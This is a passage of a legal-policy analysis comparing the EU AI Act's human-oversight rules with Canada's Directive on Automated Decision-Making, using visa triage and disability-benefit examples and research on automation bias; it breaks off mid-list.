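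The draft also changed the rule at Levels I and II. Systems could still make decisions without a human reviewing them first, but humans would take part in quality assurance and could override the results, including bad refusals.

At every level, another proposed duty (6.3.3 in the draft) would require the department to document client complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides of the system, and to use these records to find and correct problems. Suppose officers in five cities each overrule a claims tool a few times a month, usually for people whose disability makes their hours irregular. No single officer sees enough cases to notice the pattern, but the department's records would show it.

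The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) presents this proposal, under protections for persons with disabilities, as a way to document system failures and take corrective action. The Secretariat was thus treating an override mainly as evidence about the system. The records could also provide evidence about officers, such as one who never overrides a tool that her colleagues correct every week. They would not capture the most worrying cases, in which the system is wrong and the officer agrees with it. To find those, someone has to re-examine a sample of the files that officers approved without changes.

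The draft would also have helped people who were refused, because at Level II and above the department's explanation would have had to include how officers used the system's output. A claimant who learned that the officer had adopted the recommendation unchanged would at least know what to ask about on appeal.

The Treasury Board adopted its amendments on 24 June 2025, but the draft is not a reliable guide to their wording. The Secretariat's page on the questionnaire, dated 28 May 2026, lists the duty to consult lawyers as subsection 6.3.12 and the duty to analyse effects on different population groups as 6.3.8. In the draft these were 6.3.10 and 6.3.7, so the text changed before adoption. Parts of the draft do seem to have been kept, since the page refers to a second reporting requirement, 6.5.2, which was in the draft but not in the 2023 text. The new numbering is consistent with the duty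 to record overrides having been kept too, but that is weak evidence that the Treasury Board adopted it. The Government of Canada's summary of the amendments mentions stronger testing and monitoring but not overrides.

The rule that a human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV probably still applies. It appears in both the 2023 text and the draft, and nothing in the government's summary suggests that the Treasury Board dropped it. The Secretariat's page also confirms that human involvement still increases at higher levels. The draft's language on accuracy, appropriateness and overrides is less certain, so a lawyer for a refused applicant should cite it as a proposal unless the same words appear in the adopted directive.

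### The visa-application triage

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), for example, puts its visitor visa tool at Level II in *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question. IRCC began using the tool in 2018 for online applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated the models for those two countries and added a third for all other countries. *Q-1772* gives 21 January 2022 as the date the tool's assessment was published.

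As IRCC (2022) explained when it expanded the tool, the work is divided between software and officers:

1. The tool identifies routine applications, such as some from people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years.
2. It can approve the *eligibility* part of a routine application, meaning that the person meets the conditions for the visa. It sorts the other applications by complexity and sends them to officers, who assess eligibility themselves.
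3. For every application, an officer assesses *admissibility*, which includes security and criminal checks.
4. The officer makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility.

The tool cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal. IRCC reported that the tool made assessing routine files 87 per cent faster.

On a routine file, the officer makes the final decision but may not have assessed eligibility herself, because she relies on the tool's finding unless something leads her to question it. This arrangement is easier to accept because the tool's finding favours the applicant. A wrong finding may lead Canada to admit a visitor who did not qualify, but it does not cause a qualified applicant to be refused.

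The directive does not require IRCC's arrangement, in which software may help an applicant but only an officer may refuse her. At Level II, the directive lets a system decide alone, whether it approves or refuses. At Level III, a human must make even the favourable decisions. IRCC's arrangement probably protects applicants better than the directive does at Level II.

But it is also a protection that IRCC could withdraw. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, points out that section 186.1 of the immigration statute permits automated systems to make decisions. If IRCC wanted the tool to refuse visas, it would have to update the impact assessment, because the system's function would have changed. If the new score stayed at Level II, the directive's rule on human involvement would not require an officer to make the refusals. (Duties of procedural fairness would still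 apply.)

According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, other IRCC systems, those for electronic travel authorisations and for emergency travel from Ukraine, already make the final approval decision themselves in some cases. The same page states that tools that neither make nor recommend a decision about a client don't need an assessment. It applies this to several tools that only assign files to officers, including the one for study permits. A tool without an assessment has no impact level, so none of the level-based rules apply to it.

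IRCC has added some checks on the visa tool, whose rules come partly from officers and partly from machine learning on past applications. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes reviews of such rules by lawyers, policy specialists, migration officers and data analysts, and adds that the system does not create or use new rules on its own. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains that some applications the tool selects for automatic approval go to an officer for a full review instead. This is a good way to test the tool, because the officer's conclusion can be compared with the tool's, but it does not test how well officers handle files that the tool has already approved.

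Sorting could also influence refusals indirectly, because an officer who knows that the tool did not approve a file might hold that against the applicant. IRCC trains its officers that the lack of an automatic approval does not mean they should refuse. For a similar tool that handles visitors' applications to extend their stay, IRCC says it expects officers to approve most of the applications the tool passes on to them.

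The peer review is less reassuring. The portal entry for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) includes a review that the National Research Council, a federal research body, prepared in 2018, a year before the directive. According to the entry, the review does not cover everything in the directive. It also cannot have evaluated the third model, which now handles applications from most of the world, because that model came more than three years after the review.

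The assessment also leaves out some of what applicants care about. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared it and the 2018 review with Reddit discussions among people applying to come to Canada. They found that waiting and delay affected applicants in ways that the official documents did not adequately capture. People who post about their visas online may have had more trouble than most, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of harm that occur than of how often they occur. It still identifies a weakness in the scoring, because a tool that speeds up some files changes how long people wait relative to one another, and that effect adds nothing to the score if the questionnaire misses it.

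Applicants are unlikely to find out what the tool did with their files. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that applicants who had faced refusals, long delays or requests for more documents often could not tell whether automated sorting had played any part. IRCC keeps the tool's rules internal to prevent fraud. The directive requires a general notice about automation at Level II, but it guarantees an individual explanation only when the department denies a benefit or service or takes regulatory action. The department therefore does not yet have to give an explanation to someone who has waited eight months for an answer, because it has not denied the application.

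## How would each instrument treat the same decision?

A public agency pays a monthly disability benefit and receives more claims than its officers can read closely. It buys a machine-learning tool that uses each application and the attached medical records to score the claim from 0 to 100, and recommends approval at 50 or above and refusal below that. An officer sees the score and the recommendation, then decides.

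One applicant has multiple sclerosis. She can do a few hours of paid work in a good week but cannot leave her bed in a bad one. The tool gives her a score of 41 and recommends refusal. The score counts the months she had a job but leaves out her neurologist's letter explaining how little she could work during them.

The case is invented, but real agencies have similar tools. The Government of Canada's open data catalogue includes a 2023 impact assessment for software that supports disability-benefit decisions at Veterans Affairs Canada. The comparison treats the agency first as one in an EU country and then as a Canadian federal department, with the tool launching in January 2028 in both cases. The vendor has never sold the tool before, so Article 14 applies from the first day.

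| Question | AI Act | Canada's directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it apply? | Yes, the tool is high-risk | Yes, the tool assists an administrative decision |
| Who carries the duty? | The vendor for the design, the agency for the use | The senior official in charge of the program |
| May the tool refuse someone with no human deciding? | Article 14 does not forbid it, but the GDPR usually does | Yes at Levels I and II, no at Levels III and IV |
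| What must the human be able to do? | Understand, interpret, override and stop the tool, and stay aware of automation bias | At Levels III and IV, make the final decision; the 2024 draft adds review and override |
| What must the agency record? | The tool's automatic logs, for at least six months | The system's decisions; the 2024 draft adds its assessments and human overrides |
| What does the applicant learn? | That the agency uses the tool, and an explanation if she asks | From Level II, a general notice beforehand and an explanation with any refusal |

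The Canadian answers come from the directive's 2023 text, except where the table mentions the draft of November 2024.

### Coverage and responsibility

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a separate section on tools that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits. According to *Recital 58* of the act, such tools are included because applicants typically depend on these benefits and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority. The recital also mentions decisions to reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit, so the agency could not avoid the rules by using the tool only on people who already receive payments. Nor could it avoid them by hiring a contractor to run the tool, since the category includes systems used on behalf of public authorities, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in *Essential Services Spotlight*.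 The tool also does not qualify for the exemption for minor tasks, because it recommends an outcome and profiles the applicant.

The result would change if the agency replaced the tool with a points sheet written by officials, such as one that gave ten points for using a wheelchair and five for needing help with meals. Software that only added up those points would usually not be an AI system, so the AI Act would not apply. The directive probably would still apply, because the Government of Canada's scope guide includes rules that people developed using their experience, judgment and discretion. This broader scope benefits applicants, since a badly written points sheet could wrongly refuse someone just as a badly trained model could.

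The AI Act is stronger on the vendor's duties. If the tool misreads fluctuating illnesses in general, an EU regulator can require the vendor to correct the product for every customer. Canada's directive places no duty on the vendor. A department that buys proprietary software must secure a contractual right for the government to access and test it for purposes such as audits and court cases. The department can then find the fault, but the vendor must repair it only if the contract also requires that.

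In the Canadian department, the duty falls on one senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program. This makes it easier to assign blame than under Article 26, which applies to the agency as a whole. The 2023 text also refers to consequences for both individuals and institutions. The November 2024 draft left that section out, so it may no longer be in the directive.

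### If the agency removes the officer

Suppose the backlog grows and the agency wants the tool to issue refusals by itself. A team leader would watch the refusals on a dashboard and could reverse any of them or switch the tool off. Nobody would read the applicant's file before the refusal went out.

Article 14 might permit this. The team leader would need to understand the tool and have a realistic chance of catching its errors, and a regulator could well decide that a dashboard is too weak for disability claims. But the article doesn't require a human to decide each claim. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) helps explain why by defining a human overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to substantially reduce the risks by intervening. On this definition, an overseer corrects a process that can run without her, so she doesn't have to take part in every decision.

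This definition fits the team leader better than the benefits officer, who decides every claim. Article 14 is clearly meant for people like the officer too, since its clause on automation bias mentions systems that give recommendations for human decisions. The two views are compatible if one person can be both decision-maker and overseer. The officer decides the claim, and she also oversees the tool if she has the preparation and the means to correct it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* similarly argues that clicking "approve" on every case without real judgment does not make someone an overseer.

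In the EU, then, the applicant's main protection against an automatic refusal comes from the GDPR. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) explains that Article 22 generally prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but allows them with safeguards where, for example, national law authorises them. A country could therefore pass a law letting the agency automate refusals, and the AI Act's Article 14 would not prevent this as long as the oversight was effective.

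In Canada the answer depends on the impact level. The questions in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a draft from that spring, give some idea of how the department would describe this tool. The department would tick "social assistance", a category that names disability benefits as an example, and report that the tool uses personal information, analyses unstructured medical documents and serves people with disabilities. It would also have to judge how long a wrong refusal could affect someone and how easily it could be reversed.

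The department chooses its own answers, and it could understate the impact in the last two. An official could call a refusal "likely reversible" because the applicant can appeal, or "difficult to reverse" because she may lose her flat while she waits. The second answer seems more accurate if she has no other income.

If the answers put the tool at Level III, the department may not remove the officer from the decision. If the mitigation deduction lowers the tool to Level II, the directive would allow the department to refuse the applicant automatically, provided it had legal authority to automate the decision. She would receive an explanation and could use any appeal the program offers, but she would have to start the appeal herself.

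At Level III, the directive protects her from an automatic refusal more firmly than Article 14 does, but at Level II it does not protect her from one.

### If the officer stays but cannot check the tool

Now suppose the agency keeps the officer but buys a cheaper version of the tool. Her screen shows only the word "refuse", with no score, reasons or warning about the tool's weaknesses, and she has not been trained to interpret the result.

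In the EU, this version would almost certainly fail Article 14, because the officer could not properly interpret the output or understand the tool's limitations. The vendor would be in breach for supplying it that way. The agency would also have trouble showing that she had the competence, training and support that Article 26 requires.

The 2023 version of the directive is less demanding about the officer's working conditions. Even at Level III, she arguably makes the final decision just by pressing the button. The required training would help her, but the human-involvement rule doesn't require her screen to show why the tool recommended refusal. The duty to explain refusals helps indirectly because, to write the letter, somebody in the department has to find out what the tool relied on, though this may happen only after she has decided.

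According to Das and colleagues, the impact assessment for Canada's visa triage tool states that officers will not know the triage rules or receive information about the system's analysis. This is meant to keep the tool from influencing their judgment. The approach has some merit, since officers cannot defer to an analysis they never see, but it also prevents them from noticing errors in it. An EU agency that wanted to hide the analysis from its officers would probably need other trained staff who could see it, monitor the tool and correct its mistakes.

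The main contrast between the instruments is that Article 14 sets out what overseers need to do their job but leaves open whether anyone has to decide the applicant's claim. The directive guarantees her a human decision above a certain score, but the 2023 text has much less on what would make that decision more than a formality. Either gap could hurt her. An informed officer with the power to approve her claim would be worth more to her than an uninformed one whose approval the rules require, but neither instrument ensures that the officer has read the neurologist's letter.

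### How far the 2025 amendments narrow the gap

The June 2025 amendments probably narrow the gap, but how far depends on how much of the November 2024 draft the Treasury Board adopted. The most important part for the applicant is the rule that humans must review recommendations at Level III for accuracy and appropriateness.

An officer who accepts the 41 without opening the medical evidence has not checked whether the recommendation is accurate. Under the 2023 text, the department could reply that a human had made the final decision, but under the draft that reply would no longer be enough. The draft is more direct here than Article 14, which requires that the officer be able to override the tool but doesn't itself require her to review the case.

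However, the draft has no equivalent to Article 14's requirements for the product itself. A department could order its officer to check for accuracy and still give her a screen that makes checking slow. The draft also has no rule on how much time she gets.

The Government of Canada's draft would help more with records and notices. The 2023 text requires the department to document the decisions of automated systems, and a tool that only recommends arguably makes none. The draft extends this duty to the system's "decisions and assessments", which clearly includes a score of 41. The notice to applicants would also have to disclose that a system will make or assist the decision, so the department could not leave the system out on the ground that an officer decides.

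In its current instructions for the impact questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to have information ready on the record of the system's recommendations or decisions, and on any accompanying log or explanation. This is some evidence of how things work now, but it is advice on filling in a form, so it doesn't prove that the wording of the duty changed.

In the EU, the agency must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. Other laws may require the agency to keep them longer. An appeal over a disability benefit can easily take more than six months, so the applicant's lawyer should ask for the logs early.

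Under the AI Act, the applicant may also have to ask for her explanation. Article 86 gives her a right to learn what role the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were, whereas the Canadian department has to send its explanation with the refusal. Many people who are refused will not know they can ask, although national administrative law may entitle them to reasons anyway. Article 86 still improves on the Commission's original proposal, which, as Palmiotto recounts, scholars had criticised for giving people harmed by AI no new rights.

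### A private employer sorts job applicants

A private company could instead use a similar tool to score job applicants. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a hypothetical tool that screens 500 CVs overnight and gives a hiring manager the ten candidates it rates most suitable. The manager glances at the list and invites all ten.

In the EU, the tool is high-risk, and the vendor and the employer divide the duties as before. (Ropes & Gray give 2 August 2026 as the starting date, which was correct before the Omnibus.) The 490 candidates who are not invited, 98 per cent of the total, may be rejected without anyone having looked at their CVs. The ten invitations are the least worrying part of this example because the manager will meet those candidates and can change her mind.

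To comply with Article 14, the vendor should at least let the manager see how the tool ranked the other candidates, open their CVs and add someone to the list. A screen that showed only ten names would make it very hard to override a rejection. But Article 14 doesn't oblige her to open any of the 490 CVs. For those candidates, the GDPR again matters more, since its rule on solely automated decisions covers private firms too. The rejected candidates could argue that no human decided to reject them. The employer would then have to point to something the manager did about their applications, and her glance at the ten names on the list would be poor evidence of that.

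In Canada, the directive doesn't bind this company, though other laws, such as anti-discrimination law, still apply. If a federal department used the same tool to fill a vacancy, and the tool was at Level III, it would be unclear which decision is "final". The department might say the final decision is the choice of whom to hire, which a human makes. A candidate whom the tool screened out might say that, for her, it was the screening. Her reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but the 2023 text does not settle the point.

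### A tool that only summarises files

In another version of the disability benefit case, the tool gives no score or recommendation. It summarizes a 300-page medical file in two pages, and the officer decides the claim.

Veterans Affairs Canada uses a tool like this, called the Claim Summary Tool. According to the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the tool organises the records in disability-benefit applications into a structured summary with links to the original documents. The directive covers such tools, so the department has to meet the requirements for the tool's impact level.

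Under the AI Act, the vendor could argue that the tool falls outside the high-risk category because it does not evaluate eligibility. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the example of a system that only indicates which body or person should assess a benefit application, and places it outside that category. A summary bears more directly on the decision, since it affects what the officer knows about the claim. The vendor's better argument is probably that the tool falls within the category but qualifies for the exemption because it only does preparatory work.

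Whether the tool qualifies for the exemption depends on what its summary contains. A tool that lists diagnoses, dates and treatments, each with a link to its source, has a good chance of qualifying. If it also rates the illness as "moderate", or separates strong evidence from weak, it has begun to assess the claim. Rating someone's health from her records would also look like profiling, which rules out the exemption. A vendor could therefore lose the exemption through a software update that adds one such label.

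If the exemption does apply, the officer gets none of the abilities that Article 14 would give her. Palmiotto criticises EU law for this kind of result, arguing that its categories fit poorly with systems that assist officials without replacing them. Her example is a British visa tool that sorted applicants by risk, partly by nationality. The Home Office defended it by saying that it only allocated applications and did not decide them. The directive's broad definition addresses much of her criticism, at least about which systems the rules should cover.

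Its human-involvement rule adds little here, however. If the summary leaves out the neurologist's letter, the officer may think carefully, refuse the claim, and still have made the final decision herself. Even the November 2024 draft might not help, because it would require humans to review a system's "decisions or recommendations", and a summary is neither. The officer could find the missing letter by checking the summary against the file, but reading 300 pages would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

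## What do the two texts say about automation bias?

The AI Act mentions automation bias in Article 14. Canada's directive does not mention it in either the 2023 text or the November 2024 draft, although comparisons sometimes attribute the term to both instruments. Canada's federal government defines the term in a guide on generative AI, but that guide is advice to public servants and is separate from the directive.

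### Errors of omission and commission

Much of the early research on automation bias comes from aviation. Airlines automated their cockpits partly to prevent human error, and psychologists then found that the automation led people to make new kinds of errors:

- In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. If a benefits officer relies on software to flag missing documents, and it overlooks a missing medical report, she may overlook it too.
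- In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The officer makes this error if she refuses the applicant with multiple sclerosis because the screen recommends refusal, although the neurologist's letter is in the file.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a simulator experiment with 80 students. Each student completed eight simulated flights, each lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone.

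Half the students also had an automated aid that announced the map and gauge events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events, and on another 6 occasions it gave an instruction that conflicted with the map or the gauges. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 per cent) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). (In her discussion, Skitka puts the accuracy of students with the aid at 65 per cent on these events, but her average implies 59 per cent.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The result for wrong instructions has no comparison group, because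 students without the aid had no instructions to follow.

Yet students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An agency that scrapped its software to eliminate automation bias could therefore make more mistakes in total. But the people whose cases the software gets wrong may be worse off than if the officer had worked without it.

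The students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that 82 per cent of its instructions were appropriate, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about cockpit design. The experiment is weaker evidence about a benefits office, because the students had ten seconds to notice a gauge in the red zone, whereas an officer has professional training and may have several minutes to read a file. But training doesn't make people immune, as Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 when wrong computer recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

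### What overseers must be able to "remain aware" of

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" that they may be "automatically relying or over-relying" on what the system produces. Providers don't have to show that overseers are free of automation bias.

The word "remain" suggests that a single warning about automation bias is not enough, because an officer may well forget it within a year. The provider could repeat the warning in the interface or supply a refresher exercise, though the act does not specify a method.

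Awareness of automation bias concerns the officer's own behaviour, while Article 14(4)(a) already covers knowledge of the system's limitations. Skitka's first experiment shows why the two are different. The students knew that the aid made mistakes but often followed it even when it was wrong.

"Automatically relying" and "over-relying" also seem to describe different failings. An officer who approves recommendations without thinking relies on them automatically, even if every recommendation is correct. An officer who thinks carefully but gives more weight to the tool's score than to the medical evidence over-relies on the tool. On this reading, an office cannot rule out automation bias by showing that its software is accurate.

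The definition fits errors of commission better than errors of omission, because it refers to reliance on an output. When software fails to flag a missing medical report, there may be no obvious output for the officer to rely on. A regulator could argue that the absence of a flag is itself an output, or could use the separate requirement that overseers be able to detect anomalies. But a provider that read the clause narrowly might attach a warning to every recommendation and do nothing about problems its software fails to flag.

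### Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism

Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) is the most detailed legal analysis of the clause. They argue that the choice of this one bias is poorly explained, that the duty does not match the causes of the bias, and that authorities will struggle to enforce it.

Article 14 of the AI Act appears to be the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. Overseers can also show *confirmation bias*, which is looking for evidence that supports what they already believe, or *algorithm aversion*, which is trusting a program less than a person even after seeing that the program is more accurate.

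This selectiveness could lead a provider to worry only about over-reliance and display doubts about every output. Officers might then reject correct recommendations, which would harm the agency and the applicants. The concern is reasonable, but the rest of Article 14 limits the risk by requiring that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly and that their oversight be effective. A provider whose warnings led officers to reject good recommendations would have trouble meeting those requirements.

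The drafting history only partly explains the clause, which was already in the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021. An opinion from the European Parliament, which Laux and Ruschemeier quote, raised the concern that people might trust AI more than their own judgement and lose chances to practise their skills. It also referred to experiments. The final recitals, which explain the purpose of the act's provisions, do not include this reasoning.

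The Parliament's opinion explains why lawmakers cared about automation bias, but not why they named no other bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have been more willing to accept errors people make by rejecting a machine's advice than errors that shift power to the machine. On this view, the clause protects human autonomy. This is possible but remains a guess, because Article 14 does not list autonomy among the purposes of oversight, as Corrêa and colleagues observed.

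#### Who causes the bias, and who has to deal with it?

The strongest part of the criticism is that the act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Research links automation bias to many factors, including tiredness, workload, training, task complexity, how the screen presents information and whether people are accountable for the outcome. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload and working environment, and chooses who does the job.

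A deployer's choices can defeat human oversight. *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes an example from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Advisers had authority to override a system's classifications, but often could not use it effectively because of heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation, most of which a better interface would not have fixed.

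Laux and Ruschemeier try to close the gap by reading Article 14 together with Article 26, which requires overseers to be competent, trained and supported. They argue that if lawmakers considered automation bias important enough to name, deployers must also make their staff aware of it, as far as the deployers control its causes.

Under Article 26, an officer who has never heard of automation bias arguably lacks training that she needs. A limit on her workload is harder to derive from the article, which also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources. An employer facing a fine could also point to the drafting history. Lawmakers discussed moving a significant part of the oversight duty to users and deployers, but the final wording of Article 14 does not do so.

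Laux and Ruschemeier give too little weight to Article 14(3), which lets the provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. Because the deployer must follow the instructions for use, a provider could state in them that an officer should decide no more than 30 disability claims a day. The provider's duty would then cover workload, one of the causes of automation bias inside the office. However, a provider has little commercial reason to include such a limit, especially if a competitor promises that its product lets an officer decide 100.

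#### Can anyone prove it?

Awareness is a state of mind, and courts often rule on states of mind, for example when they decide whether a defendant acted intentionally. It is harder to show that automation bias caused a particular decision. If the officer refuses the applicant with multiple sclerosis, no one can tell from the refusal alone whether she followed the tool without thinking or read the neurologist's letter and found it unconvincing.

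Psychologists usually establish a bias through experiments with many decisions, and recreating an office's working conditions after the event would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert testimony. An expert could examine what the officers knew about the bias and use the time stamps to see how long they spent on each decision.

The officer's own account may not settle the matter, even if she is honest. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which use computer displays, and found they were likely to remember seeing cues that had not been there. An officer could similarly believe she checked a document she never opened. A record of which files she opened would be better evidence than her memory.

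It can also be unclear what the correct decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it falls below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not depend only on that ratio. If the overseer accepts the tool's list, nobody can be certain that she made an error, much less that automation bias caused it.

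These difficulties matter more for some legal questions than for others. An applicant can challenge a refusal as wrong without proving why the officer made it. A regulator can check whether the vendor provided useful measures against the bias without reconstructing one officer's thoughts. If the office has used AESIA's forced-error exercise, the regulator also has many decisions with known correct answers. These exercises work best for clear mistakes, such as a payment counted twice, and less well for disputes about fairness.

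Laux and Ruschemeier would go further and judge providers by whether their measures make overseers aware of automation bias. They reason that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nothing should not be enough. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a provider could comply by adding one sentence to a manual that few officers read.

They mainly propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases, so that the requirements can change as researchers learn more. The draft European standard has a heading on testing for automation bias, which is a step in that direction. They also propose that providers who claim the Article 6(3) exemption should have to address automation bias in their self-assessment, since a tool that only "supports" an officer can still influence her too much.

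They chose standards partly because they thought lawmakers were unlikely to amend the act soon. Lawmakers amended it through the Omnibus within a year of the article, but did not change the wording on automation bias.

### Where Canadian documents mention it

The directive's 2023 text uses "biases" in its testing requirement to mean faults in the data and the model. This may be one reason people think it covers automation bias. The term itself appears in only one of these federal documents:

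| Document | Does it name automation bias? | What it has on the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive, 2023 text | No | training on the system; a human final decision at Levels III and IV |
| Draft amendments, November 2024 | No | wider training, review of outputs and records of overrides |
| Directive as amended in June 2025 | Not in the government's summary of the changes | stronger testing and monitoring |
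| Current impact questionnaire | Not in its topic headings | questions on procedural fairness and data quality |
| Peer-review guide | No | checks on training and points of human intervention |
| Guide on generative AI, version dated September 2023 | Yes, with a definition | advice to form a view before consulting the tool |
| Guide on agentic AI | No | warnings about overreliance |

The entries for the amended directive and the questionnaire are weaker evidence than the others, because a short summary can leave out a clause and a question about over-reliance could come under a heading such as procedural fairness. Unless someone can quote a clause in the current directive that names automation bias, the accurate description is that the directive addresses the problem indirectly.

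The indirect measures give each department a lot of discretion. In the 2023 text, training covers the system's "design, function, and implementation". An officer could learn how the tool scores employment history without learning that people tend to accept a score once they have seen it. The Government of Canada's 2024 draft would extend training to everyone who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions relating to a system, and would include how to oversee it. A department could use that training to teach staff about automation bias, but the draft does not require it to. The draft's override records would not make up for this, because an officer who accepts an error leaves no override to record.

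The Government of Canada's peer-review guide has the same gap. It lists eleven areas for reviewers to assess, and none of them is how officers respond to the system's output. A well-informed reviewer could still raise the issue, because the guide encourages comments on other technical and ethical matters, but a reviewer could also complete the whole list without considering it.

The Government of Canada's generative AI guide is much more explicit. It defines automation bias as a tendency to favour automated results even when other sources contradict them. Unlike Article 14, it also names confirmation bias. The guide warns that a user whose prompt reflects her own assumptions may get an answer that reinforces them. It advises public servants to form their own views first and always review the output, even when a system seems reliable.

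This is good advice, but it is written for tools that generate text, images or other content. An officer whose software produces only a score might never have a reason to read it.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* covers systems that carry out tasks, such as updating records, and also produce content. It warns that workload pressure can gradually lead employees to treat recommendations as decisions. It advises departments to watch staff for overreliance, have experts occasionally do the agent's work by hand for comparison, and plan for fatigue among the people who review its actions. These suggestions are more useful to an office manager than the wording of Article 14(4)(b), but they are only guidance.

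### What reduces the bias?

Skitka tried several remedies in another simulator experiment, with 144 students. Half the crews had one person and half had two. Some students were told they *could* check the aid's instructions against the other instruments, and others that they *must*. A third group had to check every instruction and was also taught about automation bias and how to prevent the errors it causes. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with each instruction.

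| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
| --- | --- |
| Could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Taught about automation bias, and must check | 2.59 |

Teaching students about the bias reduced errors of commission by about a third compared with the ordinary training. The difference between "could" and "must" was not statistically significant. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member had a measurable effect. None of the remedies reduced errors of omission, and students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern for training and crew size in the published study.

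If benefits officers responded like these students, they would follow about 38 of 60 wrong recommendations after ordinary training and 26 after training on automation bias. The short lesson would spare 12 people a wrong decision, which is a worthwhile gain, but officers would still follow more than four in ten of the wrong recommendations. The students did the task straight after their training, so the experiment does not show whether the lesson would still work months later.

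The result for two-person crews does not show whether the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification will work, because the act requires two people to verify a match separately. In the experiment, the students in each crew monitored the same display together, and the second person also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. The result is better evidence against simply adding another busy officer at the same screen.

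It also casts some doubt on the review rule in Canada's 2024 draft. The rule requires officers to check recommendations for accuracy, much as the students were told that they must verify the aid, and that instruction did not clearly reduce their errors. The comparison is imperfect, because an officer can lose her job for ignoring a rule and the students did not face that risk. Still, a department should not assume that officers who are told to check recommendations will do so carefully.

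Accountability may reduce automation bias, but it is hard to impose. Mosier and colleagues found that experimentally making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. However, this link comes only from a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel responsible. Under Canada's directive, then, making a senior official responsible for a system probably won't be enough to make the officers using it more careful.

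Changes to the interface could work better than a label, depending on what they make the officer do. The generative AI guide cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who reported that "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people stop and think before they accept a machine's answer, can reduce overreliance. For example, a benefits system could ask the officer to enter a provisional decision before it displayed the score. This would follow the guide's advice to form a view first, but it would also reduce the time savings for which the agency bought the tool.

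Explanations are less certain to help. According to Simmons & Simmons, the EDPS warns that they may even cause overreliance. An officer who reads a clear paragraph on why the applicant's work history disqualifies her could spot the tool's mistake, or could decide there is no need to open the medical records. A vendor that adds explanations to help officers interpret the output, as Article 14(4)(c) requires, should therefore test whether the explanations worsen automation bias.

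A duty of awareness will probably reduce errors of commission somewhat if providers and deployers teach people about the bias properly. It probably won't reduce errors of omission much, and a warning label alone may achieve almost nothing. Article 14(4)(b) would be more useful if regulators treated awareness as one part of effective oversight and asked for evidence that officers catch mistakes. To find errors of omission, an office could have someone examine a random sample of files without seeing the software's flags, then compare the results.

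## Can people provide the oversight that the rules ask for?

People can sometimes provide this oversight. Both instruments assume that an officer reviewing a wrong recommendation will notice and correct the mistake. In several large experiments, people did this badly, and some rejected good advice about as readily as bad advice. But staff at an American child-protection hotline often corrected their software's mistakes, probably because they could see information that the software had lost.

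### Three ways a reviewer can fail

Suppose a benefits tool makes recommendations on 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. An officer reviews them all. She can fail in three ways:

- She accepts wrong recommendations. If she approves everything, all 100 errors stand.
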